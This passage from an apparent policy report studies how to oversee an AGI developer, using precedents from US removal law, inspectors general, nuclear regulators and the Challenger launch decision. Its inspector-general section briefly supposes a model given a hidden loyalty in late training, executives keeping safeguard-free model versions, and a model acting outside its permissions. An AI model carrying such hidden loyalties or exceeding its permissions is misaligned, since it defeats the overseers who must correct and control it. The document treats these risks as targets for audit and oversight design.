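The administration has also fired career employees outside the new category, on the theory that Article II of the Constitution, which creates the presidency, overrides civil service law. In June the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most federal employment cases, agreed to consider a challenge (Wagner, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, 2026). In October Judge Jesse Furman, in New York, rejected the theory, saying that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system"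 (Wagner, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, 2026). Furman sits on a trial court, so higher courts may disagree.

| Who | Removable at will at the end of 2026? |
|---|---|
| FTC commissioners | Yes |
| Members of similar regulatory commissions | Very probably, though the Supreme Court ruled only on the FTC |
| Federal Reserve governors | No |
| Tax Court judges | The Supreme Court left this open |
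| Inferior officers | Unsettled; older rulings allow some protection |
| Just over 8,000 career staff in policy posts | Yes, though lawsuits contest it |
| Other career staff | No, though the administration claims otherwise |

The Merit Systems Protection Board may belong in the second row. Sotomayor listed it among the agencies that *Slaughter* is likely to change, but noted that its work is mostly judicial, which might earn it an exception. Without an exception, civil servants who think the administration fired them unlawfully must appeal to board members whom the President can fire.

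### What an AGI developer would keep and what it would lose

Most of these supports do not exist in a private company. The Administrative Procedure Act binds only government agencies, and most American employees work at will. Courts would seldom help, because the general public is at risk when a chief executive overrules a safety reviewer, and they probably would not find out and might have no right to sue if they did. By contrast, a company accused by the FTC has a lawyer and a strong reason to complain if the agency breaks its own separation rules. A private company would also have no equivalent of the State and Defense Departments, which have separate budgets and separate support in Congress. It could set up two competing evaluation teams, but its chief executive could merge them.

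A private company can protect an official from being fired, a power Congress has largely lost. *Slaughter* concerns people who use the President's power, so it does not stop a company from giving its head of safety a five-year contract that only an outside trust can end. The protection would be imperfect, since courts usually award money for a broken employment contract and rarely order the employer to take the person back, but it would be more than Congress can now give an FTC commissioner.

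A statute, career staff and rival departments could all check a state-run project, but each check would be weaker than it looks. Judges tend to defer to the President on national security, and secrecy would keep many disputes from reaching them. Rival departments would help only if the project could not exclude them, as officials excluded the Secretary of State in Katyal's example. Tenure might not protect the staff who need it most, because the OPM rule treats drafting policy documents and giving policy advice to agency leaders as policy work, even for staff who decide nothing. A safety reviewer who writes recommendations on whether to launch a model could easily fit that description.

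Congress would probably also have to choose between protecting the project's overseers from removal and giving them a binding vote. The majority in *Slaughter* noted that some offices can only investigate and inform, in aid of Congress, and may hold no executive power at all. Congress could therefore probably still protect the members of a body that inspected the project and reported its findings to Congress.

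The main tool left to Congress is procedure. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies must act, and suggests that Congress could impose quorums or supermajority votes. The wording of such a rule would matter a great deal for a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. Suppose the board has five members, a training run needs the votes of two-thirds of those in office, and two members object. The President could fire both, and the remaining three could then approve the run. If the statute instead required four votes regardless of vacancies, firing the objectors would leave the project one vote short until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

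## Inspectors general and their two masters

The United States government already has inspectors general, who run offices of auditors and investigators inside federal agencies and report to Congress. They look for fraud, waste and abuse. They can examine almost anything their agency does but cannot order it to change. In July 2026 there were 70 whose posts Congress had created by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026).

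In the 1970s congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and weaknesses in the audit units that should have caught it. Congress responded by giving the department an inspector general in 1976, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the role to twelve agencies. The Senate committee behind the Act wanted to remove the "inherent conflict of interest" that arises when officials control the audits of their own programmes.

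### A supervisor who cannot stop the work

The Act puts each inspector under the "general supervision" of the agency's head, who may delegate that role only to the second-in-command. Neither may stop the inspector from starting or completing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena, according to the text published by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. The inspector must also keep Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems. The senators expected some friction from having inspectors answer to two masters, but thought the benefits far outweighed it. Inspectors will struggle to learn how the agency really works without its cooperation, but they will lose the trust of Congress if they get too close to the agency.

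The President appoints 35 of the 70 inspectors general, with the Senate's consent, mostly at the large departments. Agency heads appoint the other 35, who therefore owe their jobs to the leaders of the organisation they inspect. Where a board or commission runs the agency, it can dismiss the inspector only by a two-thirds vote.

Inspectors at the large departments also have their own line in the federal budget, which makes it hard for a department to take back money that Congress has given them. Each inspector's original request goes to Congress alongside the President's figure. An inspector who thinks a lower figure from the President would "substantially inhibit" the work can say so in the same document.

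### From a tip to a letter to Congress

An inspector can open a case because a law requires it, Congress asks, an employee complains, or on their own initiative. The office then goes directly to the agency's records, subpoenas documents from contractors if needed, and interviews people under oath. Audits examine programmes, such as how a hospital system manages waiting times, while investigations examine people, such as an employee who may have falsified those times.

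The inspector sends each finished audit to the agency, which must issue a formal decision on each finding. The inspector must also post the audit online within three days. If the evidence suggests a federal crime, the inspector refers the case to the Justice Department. Twice a year the inspector writes a summary report that includes the recommendations the agency has not carried out. The agency's head forwards this report to Congress and may add comments but not edit it.

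An inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must report it to the agency head immediately, and the head must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. Much of the value of this "seven-day letter" probably comes from the threat of one, since an agency head who knows that a letter is coming has a reason to fix the problem first.

Inspectors can recommend changes but cannot order them. The congressional investigators of the 1970s wanted an official who did not run programmes, and this separation keeps inspectors from auditing their own decisions. The Congressional Research Service sees a mild version of this problem today, because the government asks inspectors to help design anti-fraud systems they may later have to criticise.

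A few agency heads, including the Secretary of Defense, can block an inspector general's audit on national security grounds. That power would very likely cover a government AGI project unless Congress wrote a different rule for it.

### What inspectors achieve

Inspectors usually measure their results in money. They reported more than $25 billion in potential savings in the 2017 financial year, but they do the counting themselves, and the savings appear only if agencies follow their advice. Criminal cases are easier to verify. In six months of 2024, investigators at just four departments reported 200 arrests, 189 convictions and $155 million saved or recovered, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). The Partnership is a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce and has criticised the Trump administration's cuts to it.

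Critics say that inspectors spend too much time on whether an agency followed its rules and too little on whether its programmes work. The Partnership gives the example of a job training scheme, where an auditor can count the people who attended or find out how many got and kept a job. Some inspectors do examine whether programmes work. In 2018 the Labor Department's inspector concluded that Job Corps, a training programme for young people, could not show that it had helped them into suitable work. An auditor at an AI developer could just as easily check that models had passed their safety tests without checking whether the tests were any good.

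There is less evidence on whether an inspector's formal independence changes the work. Much of the debate concerns acting inspectors, who fill a post until the Senate confirms someone. An acting inspector who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who will fill it. In 2016 the leaders of the inspectors' council told the Senate that people inevitably see a permanent inspector as more independent. But when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed inspectors and their staff for a 2018 report, some replied that acting inspectors were just as independent, because they have the same legal powers and usually come from the career staff. Asking inspectors about their own independence cannot settle the question. The GAO had concluded in 1989 that independence is largely "a state of mind", which outsiders cannot easily assess.

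### The 2020 dismissals and the stronger rule

The Act has always let the President dismiss inspectors general. Since 2008 it has also required the President to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* explains that the Act did not limit what those reasons could be. The notice period gave Congress a month to press the President to reconsider.

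In April 2020 President Trump removed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had handled the 2019 whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. In May Trump removed Steve Linick, the State Department's inspector general. The notices to Congress gave little reason beyond a loss of confidence. Senators from both parties objected, including the Republican Chuck Grassley. The Congressional Research Service (2020) noted that the Obama administration had given senators a fuller explanation when it dismissed an inspector general in 2009.

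Congress tightened the rule in 2022, requiring a President to give "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an inspector (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). The new law also restricted who could serve as an acting inspector, mostly to people already working in an inspector's office. President Biden removed the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector under these requirements in 2024, but no President had yet disputed Congress's right to impose them.

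### The night of 24 January 2025

On the fifth day of Trump's second term, a White House personnel official emailed more than a dozen inspectors general to dismiss them. The two-sentence message gave "changing priorities" as the reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress had received no notice or reasons. The later court ruling put the number of dismissals at 17, while the Congressional Research Service counts 18.

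Trump told reporters that some of the inspectors were unfair or not doing their jobs, and called the firings "a very standard thing to do". The nearest precedent was in 1981, when Ronald Reagan removed the inspectors general on taking office and later rehired some. There was no notice rule at that time.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. The government replied that the notice rule interfered with the President's constitutional power to dismiss officials. Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, supported the government. He argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* that the Constitution makes dismissal at will the "overwhelming default rule" and that none of the narrow exceptions covered inspectors. Inspectors themselves therefore disagree about how much protection they should have.

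In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but refused to give the inspectors their jobs back (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025). A court will order reinstatement only to prevent harm that money cannot repair. If the inspectors returned, Trump could send Congress a proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, and the ruling said that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025).

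The reasoning about the inspectors' own losses is hard to fault, but the 30 days' notice was mainly for the benefit of Congress, which lost the chance to ask questions while the inspectors still had their files and staff. A group of senators filed a brief supporting the inspectors, but the Senate also began confirming the President's new inspectors.

Judge Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. The June 2026 ruling did not mention a notice rule for inspectors, and the Congressional Research Service considers its effect on them unclear. In July Reyes set a schedule for both sides' final written arguments. Eighteen months after the emails, the inspectors still had no remedy, although Reyes had found their dismissal illegal.

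### Successors, staff and money

The new inspectors include Cheryl Mason at the Department of Veterans Affairs, a former senior adviser to the department's Secretary. At the Education Department, acting inspector René Rocque told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts, and Trump later installed someone else. The law allowed this because the President may name any qualified person from an inspector's office to the acting role. By the end of 2025 he had replaced acting inspectors at five agencies, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). Rocque's case suggests that an acting inspector can behave independently, but that doing so is risky.

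In NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, 11 current and former staff said that some new inspectors general had promoted the President and his appointees in ways that broke their duty of independence. Some of these staff may simply dislike the new leadership. But the Congressional Research Service also notes reports that some offices now have political appointees in management posts, a marked break with past practice.

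For the 2027 financial year, the administration also asked Congress to cut the budgets of inspectors at Cabinet departments by an average of 12% from 2024 levels, and by nearly 30% at some departments, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*. Congress had refused such requests before, and on average the offices' funding had not fallen since 2024. Even so, by May 2026 the average Cabinet department's inspector had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. One cause was a programme that offered federal employees months of paid leave if they agreed to resign, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE ‘Starved’ Internal Watchdogs of Personnel, Democrats Say* (2026). A separate budget line therefore does not keep experienced auditors from leaving.

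The White House budget office put pressure on inspectors general in another way in September 2025, when it declined to release the money that Congress had approved for their council. The council shut down for more than a month. Because it hosts the website that collects inspectors' reports, as well as several offices' own sites, the public lost access to many reports and some online forms for reporting fraud. In July 2026 House Republicans introduced a bill to abolish the council.

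The Partnership counted the reports that Cabinet departments' inspectors issued in the six months to March 2026 and compared them with the average for 2020 to 2024. Audit reports fell by 15% and investigative reports by 25%. At the Education Department, audit reports fell by 66%.

These numbers count a review of one clinic the same as a review of a whole department, though the Partnership sees little sign that the offices have switched to fewer, bigger projects. A bigger problem is that a shutdown closed much of the government for 43 of those 182 days. If every office had stopped work completely, that alone could explain a fall of roughly a quarter. The pattern across departments is stronger evidence. The three inspectors' offices that lost the most staff, at Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development, lost between 25% and 31% of them. They also had the three steepest falls in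 investigative reports, between 54% and 59%. The shutdown doesn't obviously explain why the same three offices top both lists. Staff losses probably caused much of the decline, although three offices are too few to prove it.

Inspectors may also have changed what they investigate. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a left-leaning research institute, found that few inspectors had published investigations of alleged misconduct by the new administration in its first nine months, and suggested fear of retribution as one cause. Nine months is short for a serious investigation, but inspectors who had watched the January firings had an obvious reason to pick safer subjects.

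### An inspector for an AGI developer

An inspector general for an AGI project would need access to at least three kinds of records without going through the people who produced them.

Compute records would show whether the developer was training models that it had not declared. Suppose the project has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Approved jobs account for 64 million, and repairs and idle time for another 5 million. That leaves 3 million unexplained, equal to about 4,200 chips running all month. The cause might be sloppy bookkeeping, or it might be a training run that nobody submitted for safety review. An auditor who can compare the electricity bills, the job scheduler and the list of approvals has a good chance of finding out which.

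Training logs would let the inspector check that staff were using the same model the safety team had tested. They would also show what data went into the final stages of training, when somebody could most easily give a model a hidden loyalty. Logs of internal use would show which people and AI agents used each model, what permissions they had, and whether any executive had a private version with the safeguards removed.

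These logs should also be stored outside the developer's own systems. The inspectors dismissed in January 2025 lost their network access almost immediately. An AGI inspector dismissed the same way would lose access to the evidence, unless Congress or the GAO held a copy that the developer could not alter.

The law's usual qualifications for an inspector general would not be enough. Civic Source's *5 U.S.C. § 403* (2026) lists ability in accounting, auditing, financial analysis, law, management analysis, public administration or investigations. Congress could add experience in machine learning, just as it requires the CIA's inspector to have experience in foreign intelligence. The inspector would also need a team that included a few people who could train a large model, and enough computing power to rerun the developer's tests. A sole developer would employ most of the people with those skills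 and could pay far more than the government. Former employees would be the obvious recruits, but they would need to give up any shares and stay out of reviews of their own work.

It is also unclear who would check the inspector. Today inspectors' offices review the quality of one another's audits, but a sole developer's inspector would have no comparable office to review its work.

If a company built AGI under a government contract, as in MacAskill's proposal, an inspector general could examine the work, because an inspector's authority can extend to contractors. Congress could also create a special inspector for the whole project, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, where one office could trace federal money through every agency that spent it. A private developer with no federal contract would need its own inspector, who reported to the board and to an outside regulator. The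 company could promise that only a two-thirds vote of the board could dismiss the inspector, and *Slaughter* would not prevent this.

The seven-day letter would need changing too. A week is quick for billing fraud but could be far too slow for a model that had begun acting outside its permissions. The letter also goes through the agency's head, who in this case might be the person giving the model its orders. Sending it to Congress and the director at the same time, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for urgent alerts, would deal with both problems.

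Secrecy would limit who sees an inspector general's findings. Most inspectors have to publish their reports, but those at the CIA and other intelligence agencies do not, and notice of their dismissal goes only to the congressional intelligence committees. An AGI project would probably follow that model. A few dozen members of Congress would then be the only outsiders who knew what the inspector had found, and they could not discuss it in public.

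Those members would have to be able to respond quickly. Congress can hold hearings, refuse to confirm appointees, or cut off money, although a developer that earned its own revenue could survive a funding cut. Congress would also have to want to act. In 2025 the statute was clear and a judge agreed that the President had broken it, but nobody with the power to restore the inspectors did so.

The statute could rely less on the will of Congress by attaching a consequence to the report in advance. For example, it could require a training run to stop when the inspector certifies that the run had no approval, until the project's board votes to continue it. The inspector would still only report facts, and the board would still decide whether the run continues. But a court might see a report that halts a run as a use of executive power, which would make the inspector easier to dismiss.

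## Nuclear safety: the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors

Safety reviewers at an AGI developer would need a power like that of a nuclear regulator, which can refuse to let a dangerous reactor run rather than just report it, as an inspector general would. The United States has tried putting that power both inside and outside the organisation that wants to build nuclear facilities. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed it. Congress then gave civilian reactors a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but left nuclear weapons plants under the department that runs them.

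### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC to continue making nuclear weapons, encourage a commercial nuclear industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that these tasks proved incompatible inside one agency. Officials were in a hurry because they feared the Soviet Union would win what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race". Another commissioner said in 1955 that the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would kill the new industry at birth.

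The conflict showed in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, warned the AEC that nobody had enough information to say the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's regulatory staff were more optimistic because the utilities had promised further tests, and the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one. Weeks before the vote, the AEC's chairman had told Congress he intended to attend the ground-breaking. When the governor of Michigan asked for the panel's report, the AEC refused to hand over the internal document.

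Congress responded in 1957 by making the panel permanent by law and requiring the AEC to publish the panel's advice on each application. Congressional staff also considered creating a separate regulator but advised against it, mainly because they thought it would struggle to recruit enough qualified people.

The AEC instead separated regulation from development internally. In 1961 it put regulation under a director who reported to the five commissioners rather than to the general manager in charge of development. In a letter that April, the ACRS (1961) had called it "desirable" to separate the regulators from the promoters. In 1963 the regulators moved to a different site.

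The NRC's *The Nuclear Industry and the Bandwagon Market*, part of an official history, describes how the AEC handled a licensing application at the time. The regulatory staff and the ACRS each reviewed it. A three-member licensing board, including two technical experts usually drawn from outside the AEC, held a public hearing. Once the AEC had announced the hearing, staff who had worked on the case could discuss it with the board or the commissioners only on the public record. The commissioners could then review the board's decision.

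The separation between regulatory and promotional staff did not extend to the commissioners, who still both regulated and promoted nuclear power. Harold Price, the director of regulation, told Congress, "I work for the Commission and I work under their policy guidance." Between 1965 and 1970, his staff's caseload also grew by about 600% while their number grew by about 50%, leaving each of them with nearly five times as much work.

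### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor's core keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. Engineers had trusted the concrete or steel containment building to hold in the radioactivity if the emergency system failed. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core might break through the containment, a growing worry as reactors became larger. Emergency cooling had become the main safeguard, but the AEC had very little evidence that it worked. The agency had been planning a test reactor since the early 1960s, but kept diverting money from safety research to the fast breeder reactor.

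In late 1970 researchers in Idaho heated a model core nine inches long, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. About 90% of the emergency coolant flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in several ways, such as having one cooling loop where commercial plants had two to four. The result was weak evidence that real emergency cooling systems would fail, but it cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict whether they would work. At about the same time, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the metal casing around the fuel could turn brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit. Manufacturers had said it was safe up to 2,700.

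Price gave a task force a month to report and wanted no public discussion until it did. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, learned that the Idaho laboratory had dismantled the test model and that eight of the twelve researchers on the supporting tests would lose their jobs without more funding. The AEC also withheld the results from the congressional committee that oversaw it until two members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* published the story in May 1971.

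On 19 June the AEC issued interim safety criteria before Hanauer's task force had finished. Some task force members thought the computer programs used to predict emergency cooling were unproven on key points. But more than fifty plant applications were waiting, Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing delays, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder. The rule against private discussion did not apply, because it covered applications for particular plants and these criteria applied to every plant. The commissioners and the regulatory staff settled the criteria together in a series of meetings.

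The criteria had some force, since their 2,300-degree cap on the temperature of the fuel casing would make some plants run at lower power. But the head of nuclear safety at Oak Ridge told the AEC that the laboratory's staff doubted the cap would always keep the casing from becoming brittle. In December the licensing board for the Indian Point plant near New York said it did not have enough information to grant an operating licence. The board could resist more easily than Price's staff, because most of its members did not work for the AEC and it had the authority to refuse a licence.

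The AEC then held public hearings on the criteria, which took 135 days and exposed disagreements among its own experts. According to *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022), activists accused the AEC of suppressing information and intimidating dissenting staff. The final rule made small but important changes to the criteria, and the technical problems eventually proved solvable. The officials who played them down may have been roughly right about the physics, but in June 1971 they lacked the evidence to know that.

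### The split of 1974

Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, but Congress divided it partly because Nixon, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and do it faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the NRC, which opened in January 1975. Development and weapons went to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Walker and Wellock argue that the main advantage of the new arrangement was that the NRC had the final word on safety, so development officials could no longer easily overrule regulators.

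It is hard to say how much safer this made reactors. Four years later, half a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. Benson found that reactors whose operating licences took 10% longer to review later reported about 4% fewer minor safety incidents. That suggests scrutiny helps, but Benson says the data cannot establish the cause. Because the AEC itself reviewed many of the earlier reactors, the finding is better evidence for careful review than for a separate reviewer.

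### Oversight of the weapons plants

The nuclear weapons complex is probably the closest precedent for a secret AGI project. The complex has one owner, much of its work is classified, and the government considers it essential to national security. The Department of Energy also writes and enforces most of its own safety rules there. The law, as quoted in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), describes the Energy Secretary as "operator and regulator" of these plants.

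In 1988, amid growing concern about the safety of workers and the public, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to advise the Secretary of Energy. Hastings-Woodhouse took the board's membership as a model for an AGI project. The board's technical staff inspect plants the public cannot enter, and employees and contractors can bring concerns to it directly. It mainly produces formal safety recommendations, which it sends to the Secretary as letters. The Secretary can reject a recommendation but must respond publicly, according to Weapons Complex Monitor. Outsiders can therefore learn that independent experts think a classified plant is unsafe, and whether the department agrees, without learning how to build a warhead. An AGI project could copy this arrangement fairly easily.

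The board's record is mixed. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reports that earlier reviews had found its work deteriorating, largely because its members got on badly, and that the board had since fixed most of the problems. Outside pressure did not cause the decline. The board has also kept working with very few members. In October 2025, when it had two, it sent the department a report on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*).

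The vacancies predate the current administration. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) notes that the board has not had all five members since before the pandemic. DNFSB's *Press Releases* show that the board lost its quorum of three in October 2023, under President Biden, regained it when Patricia Lee joined in 2024, and lost it again within months. The defence authorisation law for the 2020 financial year stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, so Thomas Summers, the acting chair, had to leave in October 2025. Lee is the only member left, and her term ends in October 2027.

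A shortage of members has gradually cost the board its main power, which is to issue formal recommendations that the Secretary must answer in public. The emergency rule that let it issue them without a quorum lasted only a year. The Spokesman-Review reported that this authority would expire in January 2026 unless new members arrived, and they did not. The board can still offer advice, but the Secretary has no duty to answer it publicly. Before leaving, Summers delegated to senior staff the power to require reports from the department, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. But the department's refusals in 2026 showed that, without a functioning board, staff have little leverage over officials who will not cooperate.

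### Dissent inside the regulator

Moving safety review to a separate agency does not guarantee that the agency will listen to its own experts. According to an NRC poster, staff who disagree with a draft decision can file a non-concurrence, and those who disagree with a settled agency position can file a Differing Professional Opinion. Hastings-Woodhouse would copy the Differing Professional Opinion process, which has an independent panel of three and a right of appeal. Under the NRC's directive, contractors as well as employees can use the process, for legal and policy disputes as well as technical ones.

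The early version worked badly. In 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found that cases could run for years and that staff strongly believed filing one would harm their careers. The panel that reviewed the process (NRC, 2002) recommended adding the appeal, setting a 120-day limit and doing more to reduce fear of retaliation.

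Few NRC staff use the dissent process. According to the NRC (2014), staff had filed 28 opinions since 2004, and the agency had decided 24 of them. In a survey, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to use it. The agency found this encouraging because so few had any experience of the process. But staff who had dissented reported a backlash that year, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that by 2015, 13% of staff felt unable to disclose a suspected violation of the law for fear of reprisal, a share that had risen every year since 2010. The group, a long-standing critic of the industry, adds that the NRC has intervened at power plants where fewer workers reported such fears.

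In January 2018 Renee Pedersen, who had managed both of the NRC's dissent programmes for years, finished *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect for Raising Mission-Related Concerns* (2018), an internal study of about 100 pages. The NRC at first refused to release any of it, but by late June had released records in a revised response (2018) to the information request. Lochbaum, who had made the request, concluded in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018) that staff were afraid to speak up. The following spring, NRC staff were still drawing up options for how employees could report retaliation. An AGI project that copied the NRC's panel would need such a reporting route from the first day, because a fair hearing on a technical objection does little for someone who loses their career for raising it.

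### The President and the regulator since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC, and in June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress took a similar job away from the regulators in 1974. After *Slaughter*, the remaining commissioners very probably have no protection against dismissal either.

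In *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, Acharya (2026) reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, defends its independence while arguing that rising demand for electricity requires regulators to license reactors faster. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find that the reforms have made the agency more efficient, but warn that careless further changes could reduce public confidence in it. Faster licensing is not in itself evidence of regulatory capture, since some of the old rules may well have been wasteful.

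The scale of the changes makes them difficult to check. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats count 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable with fixed thresholds. The Democrats ask for every non-concurrence and Differing Professional Opinion that staff had filed against the changes, with management's replies. If staff are willing to file objections, a dissent channel can therefore be useful even when managers reject them, because it leaves a record that Congress can demand.

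### Inside or outside

The best argument for keeping reviewers inside is that insiders found the emergency cooling problem. Researchers at AEC-funded laboratories ran the tests, while reactor manufacturers thought much of the work unnecessary and resisted paying for more. The Union of Concerned Scientists later publicized the danger widely, but its report on emergency cooling contained no new technical information. At a sole AGI developer, insiders would have an even greater advantage, because nobody else would have the model or enough computing power to study it. Outside groups such as METR already test some companies' models, but they depend on the companies for access.

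Recruitment is a problem too. Congressional staff rejected a separate regulator in the 1950s because they doubted it could find enough qualified people, and a new AGI regulator would face a worse shortage. The government had about twenty years to train nuclear engineers before it divided the AEC, and it might have far less time with AGI.

The AEC's history gives much less support to letting the builder decide what to do about a danger its own staff have found. In 1956 and again in 1971, commissioners who wanted the industry to grow had to weigh incomplete evidence, and both times they went ahead. They could do so without being dishonest, because the harm from a delay was obvious and an accident was only a possibility. The leaders of an AGI project would have the same reasons to approve a model despite a warning, and the safety staff would depend on them for money and computing time, as the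 Idaho researchers depended on the AEC.

There is a good case for looking for dangers inside the developer and making the final decision outside it. But whoever makes that decision must be outside the control of the person who wants the project to succeed. If the President ran an AGI project, moving safety review to another federal agency would separate the reviewers from the builders but leave both under the President. Review by a federal agency would protect reviewers better if the developer were private, because its chief executive could not dismiss them, at least until the government decided that it needed AGI as much as the company did.

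After Three Mile Island, the NRC began stationing at least two of its own inspectors at every plant. An AGI regulator could do the same, with inspectors who work beside the research staff, read the raw logs and run their own tests, but whose pay and promotion come from the regulator. The inspectors might come to share the staff's views, so someone else at the regulator should make the final decision on a training run. The law would also have to guarantee the inspectors access and computing time, and forbid the run from starting without written approval, so that the developer would gain nothing by locking them out.

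## Safety engineers inside NASA and Boeing

Resident nuclear inspectors work beside a plant's staff, but the regulator pays them. At NASA and Boeing, the safety staff depended for their pay and careers on the organisation building the spacecraft or aircraft, which was under heavy pressure to keep to a schedule. NASA lost two space shuttles, and Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice. The four accidents killed 360 people, and after each one investigators asked why the safety staff had not prevented it.

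### The safety office before Challenger

The shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts, because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the conference call about the seals the night before launch.

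NASA had cut its safety offices as flights became more frequent. After four test flights it declared the shuttle "operational", and managers apparently concluded that routine flights needed less checking. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of the working week on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

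The safety staff who remained often answered to the people they were supposed to check. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, most safety units reported to supervisors whose job was to get the shuttle ready to fly.

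A stronger office might well have spotted the danger. In the first nine flights, hot gas had damaged or leaked past an O-ring in this type of joint only once. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, this happened on more than half. Marshall's head of quality testified that the data, once assembled, "just jumps off the page at you", but nobody had assembled it. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center in Houston had also sought to streamline the system by submitting a change that ended the reporting of flight-safety problems to the shuttle's programme managers.

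In 1985, after finding severe damage to a booster seal, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center placed a "launch constraint" on later flights, which meant the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed the constraint and then waived it for six flights in a row. The shuttle's most senior managers did not know the constraint existed.

### The call on 27 January

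The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold O-rings would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, far more soot than usual had got past the seals. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, the company's position changed during one evening.

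Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, told NASA on a conference call that the shuttle should not fly below 53 degrees. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto.

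Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes but were gone for thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the photographs and sketches again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of it. NASA's two top shuttle managers and the launch director did not know before the launch that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

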